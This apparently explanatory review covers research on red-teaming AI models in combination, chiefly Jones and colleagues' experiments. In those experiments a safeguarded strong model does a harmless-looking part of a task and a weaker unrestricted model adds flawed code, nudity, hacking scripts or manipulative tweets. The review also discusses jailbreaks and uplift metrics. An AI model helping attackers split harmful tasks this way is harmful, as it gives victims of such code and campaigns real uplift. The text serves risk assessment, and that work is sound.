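# Red-teaming frontier models in combination with weaker and stronger models before deployment

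## Why is testing one model at a time not enough?

Before a company releases a new AI model, it usually tries to learn whether people could use the model to do serious harm. Most of this work concerns cyberattacks, highly autonomous AI systems, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated a written framework for managing such risks in 2025.

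Red-teaming is a central method of testing a model before release. A red team of staff, outside specialists or other AI systems plays the attacker and looks for ways to use the new model for harm. Its findings help the company decide whether to release the model and with what protections. The new model is the *model under test*, and any other model that an attacker could use with it, weaker or stronger, is a *companion model*. Developers have mostly tested new models without companions, which wrongly assumes that a model that is safe on its own is also safe when used with other models.

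### Ability and refusal

Capability tests measure whether a model can do a harmful task, and safeguard tests measure whether it would do the task for someone who asked. Companies' frameworks commonly call for both, with a capability evaluation before the developer adds protections and an analysis of the remaining risk afterwards. Anthropic used both kinds of test when it examined whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. It measured ability with a "helpful-only" version, one without the training to refuse, which fell well short of what an autonomous campaign needs. The fully trained model refused. Capability results depend heavily on *elicitation*, the effort that testers put into getting a model or a set of models to show its full ability, and too little effort makes a model look weaker than it is.

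Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. The main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate well. Developers also construct attacks on the model and train it to withstand them. They often add filters, which are separate programs that screen incoming requests and outgoing answers. A model with such training or filters is a *safeguarded model*. An *unrestricted model* complies with harmful requests, either because its makers built it that way or because somebody removed its safeguards.

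Safeguards of this kind leave most of the underlying ability in place. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do cybersecurity or biomedical work.

A developer can maintain this arrangement only while it controls the model. A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine what it produces. If the developer publishes them, the model becomes an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, run privately and retrain. A private user can leave out the filters. The refusal training is in the weights, but further training can undo it, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small number of harmful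 examples is enough. Most people lack the computing power and expertise to retrain the largest open-weight models, but one competent team can remove a model's refusal training and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by an international group of scientists, likewise treats the spread of weights as irreversible and open-weight safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data is harder to undo because users cannot reactivate an ability the model never acquired, though they can still supply the missing information. Anyone testing a new model therefore has to assume that unrestricted models of some strength are already in circulation.

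### Two safe models and one unsafe pair

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, describe the reasoning behind single-model testing. The most capable models get strong refusal training. Less capable open models often get weaker training, which users can undo, but those models cannot manage complex harmful tasks. By this reasoning, every model on the market is safe because it is either too weak to do the harm or refuses to do it.

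Suppose a customer wants a professionally made wedding cake with a rude message about the groom in icing. The town's pastry chef has the skill but refuses, and the chef's eight-year-old nephew is willing but can't bake. An inspector checking whether a customer could get such a cake in the town tests each of them separately and passes both. The customer can still get one by ordering a plain cake from the chef and asking the nephew to add the message. The chef then supplies nearly all the skill without compromising any principles.

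Even if every model, tested alone, gets stuck on some part of a harmful task, an attacker can still complete the task if, for each part, some model can and will do it. The attacker splits the task into parts and gives each part to the model best suited to it, a method called *decomposition*.

Decomposition works only when the difficult part of a task looks innocent and the objectionable part is easy. If the difficult part is itself objectionable, the stronger model will refuse it and the weaker model will do it badly. Experiments are needed to find out how many dangerous tasks can be split this way, but at least some can. In one test, on writing code with deliberate security flaws, Jones and colleagues got a success rate of 43% from a pair of models, neither of which managed more than about 3% alone.

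It is normal for a well-behaved model to be in the chef's position. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests at rates comparable to other recent Claude models while still helping with benign security tasks and "dual-use" ones, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. Customers want this behavior, but it also means that an attacker who can phrase the hard part as ordinary security work has a good chance of getting help with it.

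### The threat model in symbols

A threat model states precisely what an attacker has, wants and may do. Jones and colleagues give one for combinations of models. The adversary has a set of models $M$, and each model $m$ in the set takes a prompt $x$ and returns an output $o = m(x)$. A success test $r$ assigns $r(o) = 1$ if the output is the harmful thing the adversary wants and $r(o) = 0$ otherwise.

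The adversary proceeds in turns. At turn $n$ it has a transcript of every earlier turn, with the model it chose, the prompt it sent and the output it received:

$$\tau = \{(m_i, x_i, o_i) : 1 \le i < n\}$$

The adversary is a function $a$ that takes the models, the transcript and the success test and picks the next prompt and the next model:

$$a(M, \tau, r) = (x_n, m_n)$$

The model $m_n$ responds to $x_n$ with $o_n = m_n(x_n)$. The adversary wins if $r(o_n) = 1$. Otherwise, it takes another turn, and it loses after $N$ unsuccessful turns.

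In the cake example, $M$ contains the chef and the boy, and $r$ is 1 only for a cake that is both well made and rude. On the first turn, the transcript is empty and the adversary orders a plain cake from the chef. The cake is well made but not rude, so $r = 0$. On the second turn, the adversary sends the boy the cake with instructions for the icing. The cake is now both well made and rude, so $r = 1$.

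These definitions don't mention refusal. The models in $M$ may differ in how strict they are, how skilled they are, which tools they can operate or what information they hold, and the adversary gains whenever their strengths complement each other. If $M$ contains a single model, or several copies of one, the definitions reduce to the ordinary single-model test.

Safety also depends on the whole set of models an adversary can use. An extra model never leaves an ideal adversary worse off, because the adversary can ignore it, and it may make new attacks possible. A reassuring result for today's $M$ may therefore not hold once someone releases another model, which is why Jones and colleagues want developers to keep red-teaming a model for as long as it is in use.

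The assumption that the adversary knows $r$, and can therefore recognise success, is an idealisation. It is reasonable for a computer script, which the adversary can run, but much less realistic for a laboratory protocol, where a beginner may have no idea whether the answer would work.

### How strong the adversary may be

As written, the definition counts an adversary as misusing a model even when the model contributed nothing. An adversary who can write the harmful output without help can paste it into a prompt and tell any model to repeat it, and the output passes the success test. A sufficiently skilled adversary therefore does equally well with one model or with ten. Asking what a combination of models makes possible only makes sense for an adversary who lacks some capability, which the paper calls a *bounded* adversary.

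Jones and colleagues describe two natural settings where an adversary has to rely on the models' abilities more than their own. The first is automated misuse. A person may well be able to write one manipulative message, but not a hundred thousand, each fitted to its recipient. To work at that scale, they have to choose a single strategy in advance and let it run unattended, so they can't add any skill beyond what is in the strategy. The second is a task beyond human skill, where the output has to come from the models because no person could produce it alone. The paper's experiments mostly concern automation, although some of the tasks would also be hard for most people.

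Many testers worry most about the novice who wants to do what an expert already can, and neither setting quite describes that person. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The same logic extends fairly easily to novices, since they are limited by ignorance. But the red team has to decide what its pretend attacker cannot do and keep to that limit. If a specialist on the team corrects the weaker model's mistakes, the team has measured a stronger adversary than it intended.

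### The difference from jailbreaking

A *jailbreak* is a prompt or procedure that makes a safeguarded model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Bengio and colleagues mention one project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from volunteers and other members of the public, and although newer models resist better, attackers still succeed at a high rate. The clear remedy for jailbreaks is to make refusals more robust, but jailbreaks are not the only route to misuse.

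Making a model refuse harmful requests more reliably does not prevent decomposition, because the safeguarded model receives a harmless request and gives a harmless answer, while another model produces the harmful output. A test that counts harmful outputs from the safeguarded model would record none, even when the two models together complete the harmful task. This is why Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model, one that behaves exactly as its developers intend, can enable harm.

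They did not try exhaustively to jailbreak the stronger models, and they accept that a good jailbreak might have beaten the combination on some of their tasks. They claim that an attacker of fixed strength can do more with several models than with one, and that this would still be true if jailbreaking became much harder or impossible. That seems right, and it implies that better safeguards on single models give attackers more reason to use combinations, since an attacker who can easily jailbreak the best model has little reason to add a second one.

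### Where the argument came from

Two lines of argument had already cast doubt on the idea that one can certify a model as safe by examining its answers. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of a phishing email that links to a malicious web page. The email itself may look ordinary, perhaps mentioning a deadline at work, and the model never sees the linked page, so it could reliably refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can have a model summarise true news stories accurately and add the misleading context afterwards. The information needed to tell good uses from bad ones is outside the conversation, so no amount of training can teach the model to make the right decision.

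They allow a few exceptions, chiefly material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They still see a use for red-teaming, which is to give early warning of what attackers can newly do so that others can build defences at the point of attack. They write that "the answer is always yes" to whether a model can be misused. That is true, but it doesn't much help someone deciding on a release, because helping with a routine fraudulent email and helping with a weapon are very different failures. Tests of model combinations could, however, provide the early warning they describe.

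The other argument is more mathematical. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) observe that a forbidden text $w$ is some structure $S$ applied to smaller pieces, $w = S(\{e_1, \ldots, e_n\})$, and that each piece may be acceptable on its own. A user can request the pieces in separate conversations, and a filter that examines one answer at a time has no access to the other pieces or the structure. The paper credits Isaac Asimov with spotting a very similar loophole in his laws of robotics, in a story where several robots each perform an innocent act and together poison a man.

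They also note that this works only if the user knows $S$. Any model will print the letters of the alphabet, but that doesn't help anyone produce a forbidden text, because they would need the text already to put the letters in order.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, at about the same time as the work on combinations. They used 744 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Safety filters would flag all of these questions if asked directly. A small model broke each question into innocuous ones, put these to a safeguarded model roughly ten times its size, and used the replies to answer the original. It gained more information this way than through an established jailbreaking method, and it set off the filters less often. The experiment measured only knowledge, and answering a multiple-choice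 question is much easier than building something harmful. They also prove that a defence which limits this kind of leakage must limit what honest users can learn, since much of the information is the same.

In the 2023 argument, the attacker has one censored model, so every piece has to pass as harmless and the attacker has to know how the pieces fit together. Adding a weaker, unrestricted model relaxes both conditions. Some of the pieces can be openly harmful if they are easy enough for the weaker model, which can also do some of the splitting and assembling.

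## How much does a second model add?

Jones and colleagues ran the main experiments on this question in April and May 2024 and published the final version of their paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. Newer models have long since overtaken every model they used, so the absolute scores are out of date. The comparisons between settings are still useful because they show when a second model helps and how easily a test can overstate its contribution.

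The study covers four kinds of harmful output: code with deliberate security flaws, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets. Each experiment pairs a strong safeguarded model with a weaker open-weight one. The weaker models were public releases with no safeguards removed, and some often refused requests.

### Two ways to split a task

In the manual split, a person decides in advance how to divide the task between the models. For example, to get code with a planted flaw, the stronger model writes a secure program and the weaker model then edits it to add the flaw.

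Some harmful tasks have no obvious harmless part to give the stronger model. For these, Jones and colleagues had the weaker model write three related but harmless tasks that need similar techniques. The stronger model solves all three, and the weaker model then attempts the original task with those solutions in its prompt as worked examples. This automates the split, so the attacker doesn't need to know how to break down the task.

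Each recipe runs once, with no retries and no feedback on whether the output works, so the researchers correctly call their results a lower bound on what combinations can do. But the results are not a lower bound on the *combination uplift*, which is the success rate with several models minus that of the best single model among them. The single models also got only one attempt, and more effort might have improved them as much as the pairs.

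### The same model in every role

To find the best single-model score, Jones and colleagues tested each language model in two ways. They gave it the whole task in one prompt, and also had it do every part of the split task, both the harmless parts and the harmful one.

The single-model split matters because splitting a task can help even without a second model. The individual requests may look more innocent, or a model may benefit from worked examples even when it wrote them itself. In the tweet experiment, Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, succeeded 47.3% of the time with one prompt and 68.0% of the time when it handled every part of the split task itself. Adding Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, raised this to 71.7%. Without the single-model figure, the whole gain of 24 percentage points over one prompt would appear to come from Opus, which added fewer than four.

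Splitting the task can also make a single model do worse. On flawed code, Mistral 7B dropped from 24.3% to 17.0% when it had to write a secure program and then make it insecure. A fair comparison therefore measures the pair against whichever single-model method did better. The choice of baseline can determine whether the pair appears to have gained anything.

### Code with planted flaws

For the flawed-code experiment, Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming problems at the level of an advanced class and named three security flaws to avoid in each, for 300 cases in total. The stronger model was Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, listed from least to most capable. The weaker model was either Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B), or one of two models from the French company Mistral, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. Jones and colleagues tested all fifteen pairings.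 OpenAI's GPT-4 graded the results and was to count a success only if the program did its job without further work and contained the requested flaw.

The table gives success rates in percent. The "alone" column has the better of the two single-model methods.

| Weaker model | Alone | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
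| Llama 2 70B | 3.3 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

Alone, Sonnet and Opus never succeeded and Haiku succeeded 3.0% of the time, because all three nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B refused almost half of the single prompts but only 3% of the time once the task was split. It still succeeded just 3.3% of the time, because it lacked programming skill. Opus supplied that skill, and the pair reached 42.7%, a combination uplift of 39 points and the largest in the experiment. The division of labour was essential, since the success rate was zero whenever Sonnet or Opus had to plant the flaw.

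That gap is too large to be due to chance. The reported standard errors, which measure the typical chance variation in a score, are 2.9 points for the pair and 1.0 for Llama 2 70B alone. They are calculated as if the 300 cases were independent, although each programming problem appears three times with different flaws. Even if the three cases for a problem always succeeded or failed together, leaving effectively 100 independent cases, the gap would be more than seven standard errors.

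Other pairings gained nothing. Mixtral scored 24.3% with Haiku and 25.3% without it. Llama 2 13B with Haiku scored 2.3%, which is less than Haiku alone. Llama 2 13B's result is easy to explain. It refused about 84% of the requests to plant a flaw, and combining two models doesn't help when both refuse. Mixtral hardly ever refused, so its result is harder to explain. It may have been bad at adding flaws to finished code, since it did worse when it edited its own code (16.3%) than when it wrote flawed code from scratch. But Mistral 7B had a similar weakness and still gained 25 points when paired with Opus.

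Mixtral's result also shows why the choice of baseline matters. Haiku appears to add eight points over Mixtral's own split, but it adds nothing over the single prompt, which any attacker would try first.

The paper's title refers to combinations of *safe* models, and the published version defines a model as safe for a given task if it fails to accomplish the task by itself, which is how developers usually test. Jones and colleagues considered calling a model safe if it always refuses to produce harmful output, but by that rule a simple spell-checker would be unsafe, while a powerful new model that refuses everything harmful would be safe however much it helped in combination. Their definition is reasonable, but two of the five weaker models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral, hardly meet it, since each produced working but flawed code in about a quarter of cases without help. The Llama pairings are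 the clear examples of individually safe models that are unsafe in combination.

### Explicit images

Splitting the task by hand also worked for images. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew a harmless picture, and a version of Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open-weight image generator, edited it to add nudity. DALL-E 3 alone refused the full request, while Stable Diffusion alone complied but drew unrealistic pictures and often left out parts of the request.

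The researchers used three sets of 100 captions, one set each for adults in everyday activities, adults in unrealistic settings such as outer space, and adults doing yoga on a beach. They graded the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one. To pass, an image had to be of high quality, show the right activity and include nudity. The pair succeeded on 14% of the everyday captions, 30% of the unrealistic ones and 54% of the yoga ones, compared with 4%, 2% and 12% for the best single-model results. DALL-E 3 could not edit images at the time, so the researchers tested only Stable Diffusion alone on the split version of the task.

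The captions for the unrealistic settings and the yoga also made the later edit easier, without asking DALL-E 3 for anything explicit. This may be part of why the everyday activities gained least. It also means that an adversary can word the harmless half of a task to suit the weaker model's limits.

### Hacking scripts

The main test of the automated split used hacking scripts. Opus wrote 130 tasks, each difficult but achievable with a single script, and GPT-4 judged whether the resulting code was correct. The stronger models were again the three Claude 3 models. The weaker models were Mistral 7B and Mixtral, because the worked examples didn't fit in the Llama 2 models' prompts.

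The gains were smaller here. The best pair, Mixtral with Opus, solved 21.5% of the tasks, against 10.8% for Mixtral alone, a gap of about 2.4 standard errors. Mistral 7B never got above 6.2% with any partner, presumably because it couldn't apply the worked examples. Haiku also solved 10.8% when it went through the split without a partner, so Jones and colleagues' statement that no single model other than Mixtral reached 4% is true only of single prompts.

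Haiku scored 10.8% with itself, 13.1% with the stronger Opus and 17.7% with the weaker Mixtral. From this the researchers conclude that both more and less capable companions can make a model more dangerous. They therefore advise developers to test a new model in combination with a broad range of others, which is the paper's best-known recommendation. The table shows how the roles differed. Its last column gives the share of tasks on which the final writer produced something other than a script, which the researchers count as a refusal.

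| Writes the final script | Solves the harmless tasks | Solved, of 130 | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | 14 (10.8%) | 55% |
| Haiku | Sonnet | 12 (9.2%) | 54% |
| Haiku | Opus | 17 (13.1%) | 52% |
| Mixtral | Haiku | 23 (17.7%) | 0% |
| Mixtral | Opus | 28 (21.5%) | 0% |

These are small numbers. Opus added three solved tasks to Haiku's total, while Sonnet, which is also stronger than Haiku, took two away. The reported standard errors are 2.7 points for Haiku with itself, 3.0 with Opus and 3.3 with Mixtral. If the runs are independent, the gap between Haiku with Opus and Haiku with itself comes to

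$$\frac{13.1 - 10.8}{\sqrt{2.7^2 + 3.0^2}} \approx 0.6$$

standard errors, and the gap between Haiku with Mixtral and Haiku with itself comes to

$$\frac{17.7 - 10.8}{\sqrt{2.7^2 + 3.3^2}} \approx 1.6.$$

By convention, researchers want to see about two standard errors before they treat a difference as real. Neither gap gets there.

The runs aren't independent, though, because every setting was tested on the same 130 tasks. Tasks that both settings solved or both failed don't help to compare them, so a paired analysis counts only the tasks that one setting solved and the other didn't. If Mixtral and Haiku together solved all 14 tasks that Haiku solved alone, plus nine more, then all nine disagreements go the same way, which would happen by chance only about once in 250 times. If the two settings solved entirely different tasks, the split would be 23 to 14, which could easily happen by chance.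 The difference would be significant at the usual 5% level if the pair solved at least ten of Haiku's 14. The published tables give only totals, so we can't tell how many of those 14 the pair solved.

For Opus, even a paired test can't make the result statistically significant. The most favourable possibility is three disagreements, all in the pair's favour, and three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time.

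The Mixtral pairing probably did better because Mixtral never refused to write the final script, and its being a weaker model probably had little to do with it. Haiku refused for more than half of the tasks. When Haiku did write a script, it succeeded about a quarter of the time, compared with 17.7% for Mixtral, although Haiku may have been refusing the harder tasks.

The advice itself has better support in the flawed-code experiment. The developer of Opus would have found a success rate of zero by testing it alone and 42.7% by adding the weaker Llama 2 70B. The developer of Mistral 7B would have found 24.3% by testing it alone and 49.7% by adding the stronger Opus. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. The second model has to supply what the first lacks, which is compliance with harmful requests if the first is safeguarded and skill if it already complies. The same pair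 can therefore test one developer's model with a weaker companion and another's with a stronger one.

### Manipulative tweets

In the last experiment, the adversary had to write three tweets that would make a particular person think less of a particular politician, given that person's past tweets. Jones and colleagues used 100 combinations of a user and an American politician, and another 100 in which the same tweets had to work on two users. They tested only Mistral 7B with Opus, because the long tweet histories quickly used up their allowance on the stronger models. GPT-4 read each user's history and predicted whether the user would engage with each tweet and think less of the politician.

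Opus alone scored zero. For single users, the pair scored 71.7%, about one standard error above the 68.0% that Mistral reached when it worked through the split task alone. For two users at once, the pair scored 33.7% and Mistral alone 25.3%, a gap of about 2.3 standard errors. That figure is probably too high, because the reported errors are consistent with treating all 300 tweets as independent, although each set of three came from one prompt about the same people.

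The researchers describe this as a rise from a 5% to a 33% improvement and suggest that combinations matter more as tasks get harder. Those percentages are relative, and in absolute terms the gain rose from 3.7 to 8.4 points. The suggestion is plausible, but a comparison of two difficulty levels with one pair of models is weak evidence for it.

In a summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues say that combinations sometimes outperform individual models by a factor of ten. The Llama 2 70B pairings and the images of unrealistic settings reached that factor. The improvement was a factor of two for the best hacking pair and at most 1.3 for the tweets.

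### Invented tasks, simulated people and a model as judge

Language models wrote all the coding and hacking tasks and the image captions. Jones and colleagues say they could find no existing collection for the misuse they wanted to study, and that generated tasks are cheap to produce and easy to adjust for difficulty. They concede that the tasks are somewhat less varied than human ones would be, but point out that very uniform tasks would have pushed scores towards 0% or 100%, whereas many scores were in between. This shows that the tasks differ in difficulty, but not that they resemble what criminals want. The results may also favour the pairs, because Opus wrote the coding and hacking tasks and then supplied help on them, and a model asked to invent challenging problems may well invent ones that suit its skills.

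Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, that earlier tests of decomposition used tasks that leading models answer without refusing or whose answers people have to check by hand. The first objection doesn't fit these results very well, since Sonnet and Opus refused nearly everything harmful, but the second does.

GPT-4 judged the code by reading it, without running it. The researchers defend using a model as the grader mainly on grounds of cost. The flawed-code experiment alone produced 12,000 outputs, and some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without a model's help. They also argue that an inaccurate grader would affect single models and pairs alike, so the main danger is a grader that prefers pairs. They consider this unlikely because GPT-4 was not among the models they tested, the same weaker model writes the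 final text with or without help, and the image experiment, which people graded, came out the same way.

The researchers make their argument about the final text for the hacking scripts and the tweets, and it applies there. It is weaker for flawed code, where the pair's output is a program by Claude with some edits and may look more polished than anything Llama 2 could write. A grader that mistook polish for correctness would favour the pair. That seems unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%, but the researchers don't report checking GPT-4's grading against experts or by running the code, so the size of the error is unknown.

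Nobody can now repeat the grading exactly. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for that version of GPT-4 and 12 May 2026 for DALL-E 3, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 3 Haiku as retired since 20 April 2026. Anthropic also retired Opus in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

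The simulated audience for the tweets is a larger problem, and the researchers acknowledge that the experiment is entirely synthetic. The tweet histories came from accounts belonging to a Russian disinformation operation, so GPT-4 was imitating users who were themselves fake. The researchers simulated the audience to keep the experiment manageable and to avoid manipulating real users. They chose these histories because they could get them without paying for Twitter's data and with fewer privacy concerns. They argue that everything apart from the tweet histories matches what a real adversary might do. That argument supports the realism of the attack, but a model's guess about a fake user is very weak evidence of whether the tweets would change anyone's mind.

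### The missing jailbreaks

The single-model scores for Claude depend on how hard the tester tries to get past its refusals. Jones and colleagues used only weak jailbreaks. If a stronger jailbreak had raised Opus from 0% to 50% on flawed code, Opus alone would have beaten Llama 2 70B combined with Opus, and there would have been no uplift from the combination.

The researchers call this possibility "largely irrelevant" in the published version because an attacker of fixed strength still does better with several models. It may be irrelevant to the claim that combinations of safe models can be dangerous, but it matters a good deal when estimating how much the second model adds.

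Brown and colleagues later compared decomposition with jailbreaking on difficult biology questions, allowing each method twelve calls to the strong model. Against GPT-5, the original form of decomposition succeeded on 45% of the questions and the best jailbreak on 19%. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best jailbreak did better, succeeding on 67% compared with 53% for decomposition. These results fit the idea that combining models helps most when the strong model is hard to jailbreak.

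### Do better models make more dangerous pairs?

Jones and colleagues claim that success rises with the ability of both the stronger and weaker model, and they expect the problem to worsen as both improve. Their tables only loosely support this.

Success rates were generally higher when the stronger model was a more capable member of the Claude 3 family, but the differences were small. On flawed code, four of the five weaker models did best with Opus, and the average success rate across all five was 23.7% with Haiku, 23.7% with Sonnet and 27.5% with Opus. On hacking scripts, Mixtral scored 17.7% with Haiku, 16.2% with Sonnet and 21.5% with Opus. The researchers describe the corresponding differences for Mistral 7B as within the margin of error, but Mixtral's gain from Haiku to Opus is also less than one standard error.

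Differences between the weaker models are much larger and less orderly. Llama 2 70B did far better than the smaller Llama 2 models, yet the 13B model did worse than the 7B model with every partner. Jones and colleagues suggest this is because the 13B model refused much more often, and their figures support that. Among attempts that produced a script, the 7B model succeeded about 18% of the time across its three pairings and the 13B model about 16%. On flawed code, Mixtral and the smaller Mistral 7B did almost equally well alone, but Mistral 7B did much better than Mixtral with Claude's help. On hacking scripts, Mixtral did better in every pairing. Ability seems to help only when it is ability at the particular task the weaker model is given, and when the model doesn't refuse.

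*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, tests the stronger model's role more directly. The researchers used one unrestricted 14-billion-parameter model to split each task and assemble the result, and varied only the model that answered the harmless-looking questions. They used 600 harmful goals from twelve domains, with five questions for each goal, and instructed the assembling model to add no knowledge of its own. Four other language models then compared the results in pairs and chose the one that would help an attacker more. Within two families of open-weight models, Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion), answers from larger models tended to produce results that were more helpful to an attacker.

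This is better evidence than the three steps of the Claude 3 family, but refusals also complicate it. DeepSeek's model declined 11% of the questions outright and did comparatively badly. GPT-5.2 declined fewer than 2% outright, expressed reluctance but still gave useful information in another 19%, and remained competitive. The judges also agreed poorly. When Liao and colleagues compared the largest Qwen3 model with GPT-5.2, at least three of the four judges picked the same winner for 81% of the goals, but all four did so for only 21%. The panel's agreement score was 0.07, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ranking the answering models also doesn't show how many of the goals an attacker would achieve, or how many the unrestricted model could have achieved alone.

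A model's size doesn't always predict how much it helps, either. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found no clear pattern of larger or newer models giving more help in its fraud scenarios, and an uncensored 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored above most of the safeguarded models. Such scores reflect both a model's ability to help and its willingness. To find out whether pairs are becoming more dangerous because models know more, an experimenter would have to hold refusals constant for both the weaker and stronger models, for instance by removing the weaker models' safeguards and checking that the stronger ones answer the same share of harmless questions.

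## Uplift compared with what?

An uplift figure is a success rate minus a baseline rate, and the choice of baseline can turn a large effect into none. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses attackers without a language model as its baseline, and relies heavily on historical cases to estimate the risk they pose. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses non-experts with public tools. In the study it describes, specialists reviewed attack plans, including ones written or revised with a model's help. They rated the instructions in some of the model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material gain over public tools only for radiological weapons, so a good plan written with a model might have been nearly as good without it.

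When the attacker has several models, the obvious baselines are other models, and there are three sensible ways to choose among them.

### Three measures

Let $V(M)$ be the share of harmful tasks that an attacker of fixed strength completes with the set of models $M$, using whichever members and methods work best. These methods include jailbreaking one model and ignoring the rest, so adding a model to the set never lowers $V$. Measured rates sometimes fall, as they did for a few pairs in the flawed-code experiment, so a tester has to take the best result over all subsets of $M$.

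The simplest measure compares the whole set with a weak unrestricted model $w$ alone:

$$U_{\text{weak}} = V(M) - V(\{w\})$$

This comparison suits someone who assumes that attackers already have $w$ and wants to know what stronger models add. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) expresses a similar comparison as the fraction of the gap between a weak and a strong model that an attack closes.

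Combination uplift compares the set with its best single member:

$$U_{\text{comb}} = V(M) - \max_{m \in M} V(\{m\})$$

This is the amount of danger a tester would miss by testing every model alone.

The marginal contribution of a new model $n$ compares the attacker's success before and after its release. If $A$ is the set of models already available, then

$$C(n) = V(A \cup \{n\}) - V(A)$$

If $w$ is in $A$ and $M$ is $A$ plus the new model, then $U_{\text{weak}}$ is at least as large as both marginal contribution and combination uplift. Either of those two can be larger than the other. Marginal contribution is larger when the new model alone beats everything attackers could do with $A$, because combination uplift is then measured from the new model's own score, which is a higher baseline than the score of $A$.

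### An invented example

Suppose attackers can already get W, a weak unrestricted model, and S, a strong safeguarded one. A developer is about to release N, which is stronger than S and also safeguarded. A red team tries 100 harmful tasks with every combination of the three models. All the numbers are invented.

| Models the attacker has | Tasks completed, of 100 |
|---|---|
| W | 10 |
| S | 5 |
| N | 20 |
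| W and S | 40 |
| S and N | 20 |
| W and N | 50 |
| W, S and N | 50 |

With all three models, the attacker completes 50 tasks. With W alone, the attacker completes 10, so the uplift over the weak model is 40 tasks. The best single model is N, which the red team can jailbreak often enough to complete 20 tasks, so the combination uplift is 30 tasks. Without N, the attacker already completes 40, so N's marginal contribution is 10 tasks.

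N's developer could truthfully say that N and its companions make attackers five times as successful as W does, or that releasing N makes them a quarter more successful than before. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. That is good advice, but it doesn't help here because the figures of 40, 30 and 10 are all absolute and differ only in the baseline.

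Marginal contribution also depends on the order of release. S came out before N and added 30 points to W's 10, which left N only 10 to add. If the same N, with the same safeguards, had come out first, it would have added 40 points and S would have added none.

### Many small releases, and one small model

Suppose the available set grows one model at a time from $A_0$ to $A_K$. The marginal contributions then add up exactly to the total rise:

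$$V(A_K) - V(A_0) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ V(A_k) - V(A_{k-1}) \right]$$

Suppose a rule permits any release that adds fewer than five points. Ten releases that add four points each would all pass, and together they would take attackers from 10 tasks to 50. The same rule would have blocked N if it had come out when attackers had only W, although the outcome would have been the same.

A model that looks unimportant can cause a sudden jump in what attackers can do. Suppose S has been on the market for a year, but the only unrestricted models are too weak to make use of its help, and attackers with everything available complete 8 tasks. Someone then publishes a small unrestricted model that completes only 7 tasks alone but is just capable enough to adapt S's harmless answers to harmful ends. With both models, attackers complete 45 tasks. The small model's marginal contribution is 37 tasks, most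 of which is due to S's skill. Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus were a pair like this in the flawed-code experiment by Jones and colleagues.

Neither developer is likely to notice the problem in advance. The developer of S finished its pre-release tests a year ago, and the developer of the small model may see no reason to test such a weak model. Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again after a material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use or the form of release. These are all changes to the developer's own model, but here the danger comes from another developer's model. They also recommend periodically reviewing whether cumulative trends in capability have shifted the right threshold for release. Such a review could catch the problem if it covers combinations.

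### Questions that need a strong model

In 2025, Brown and colleagues published a benchmark to measure how much a safeguarded model adds to a weak one, and they revised it in 2026. They define uplift as the first of the three measures, and they score the weak model by asking it questions directly.

Existing tests left little room for such uplift to appear. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, most of the models tested scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak, including weak ones. An attacker whose weak model already scores that high has little use for a stronger one. Other tests didn't provoke refusals. Two Claude Sonnet models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge that Glukhov and colleagues had also used, so an attacker could get those answers by asking directly.

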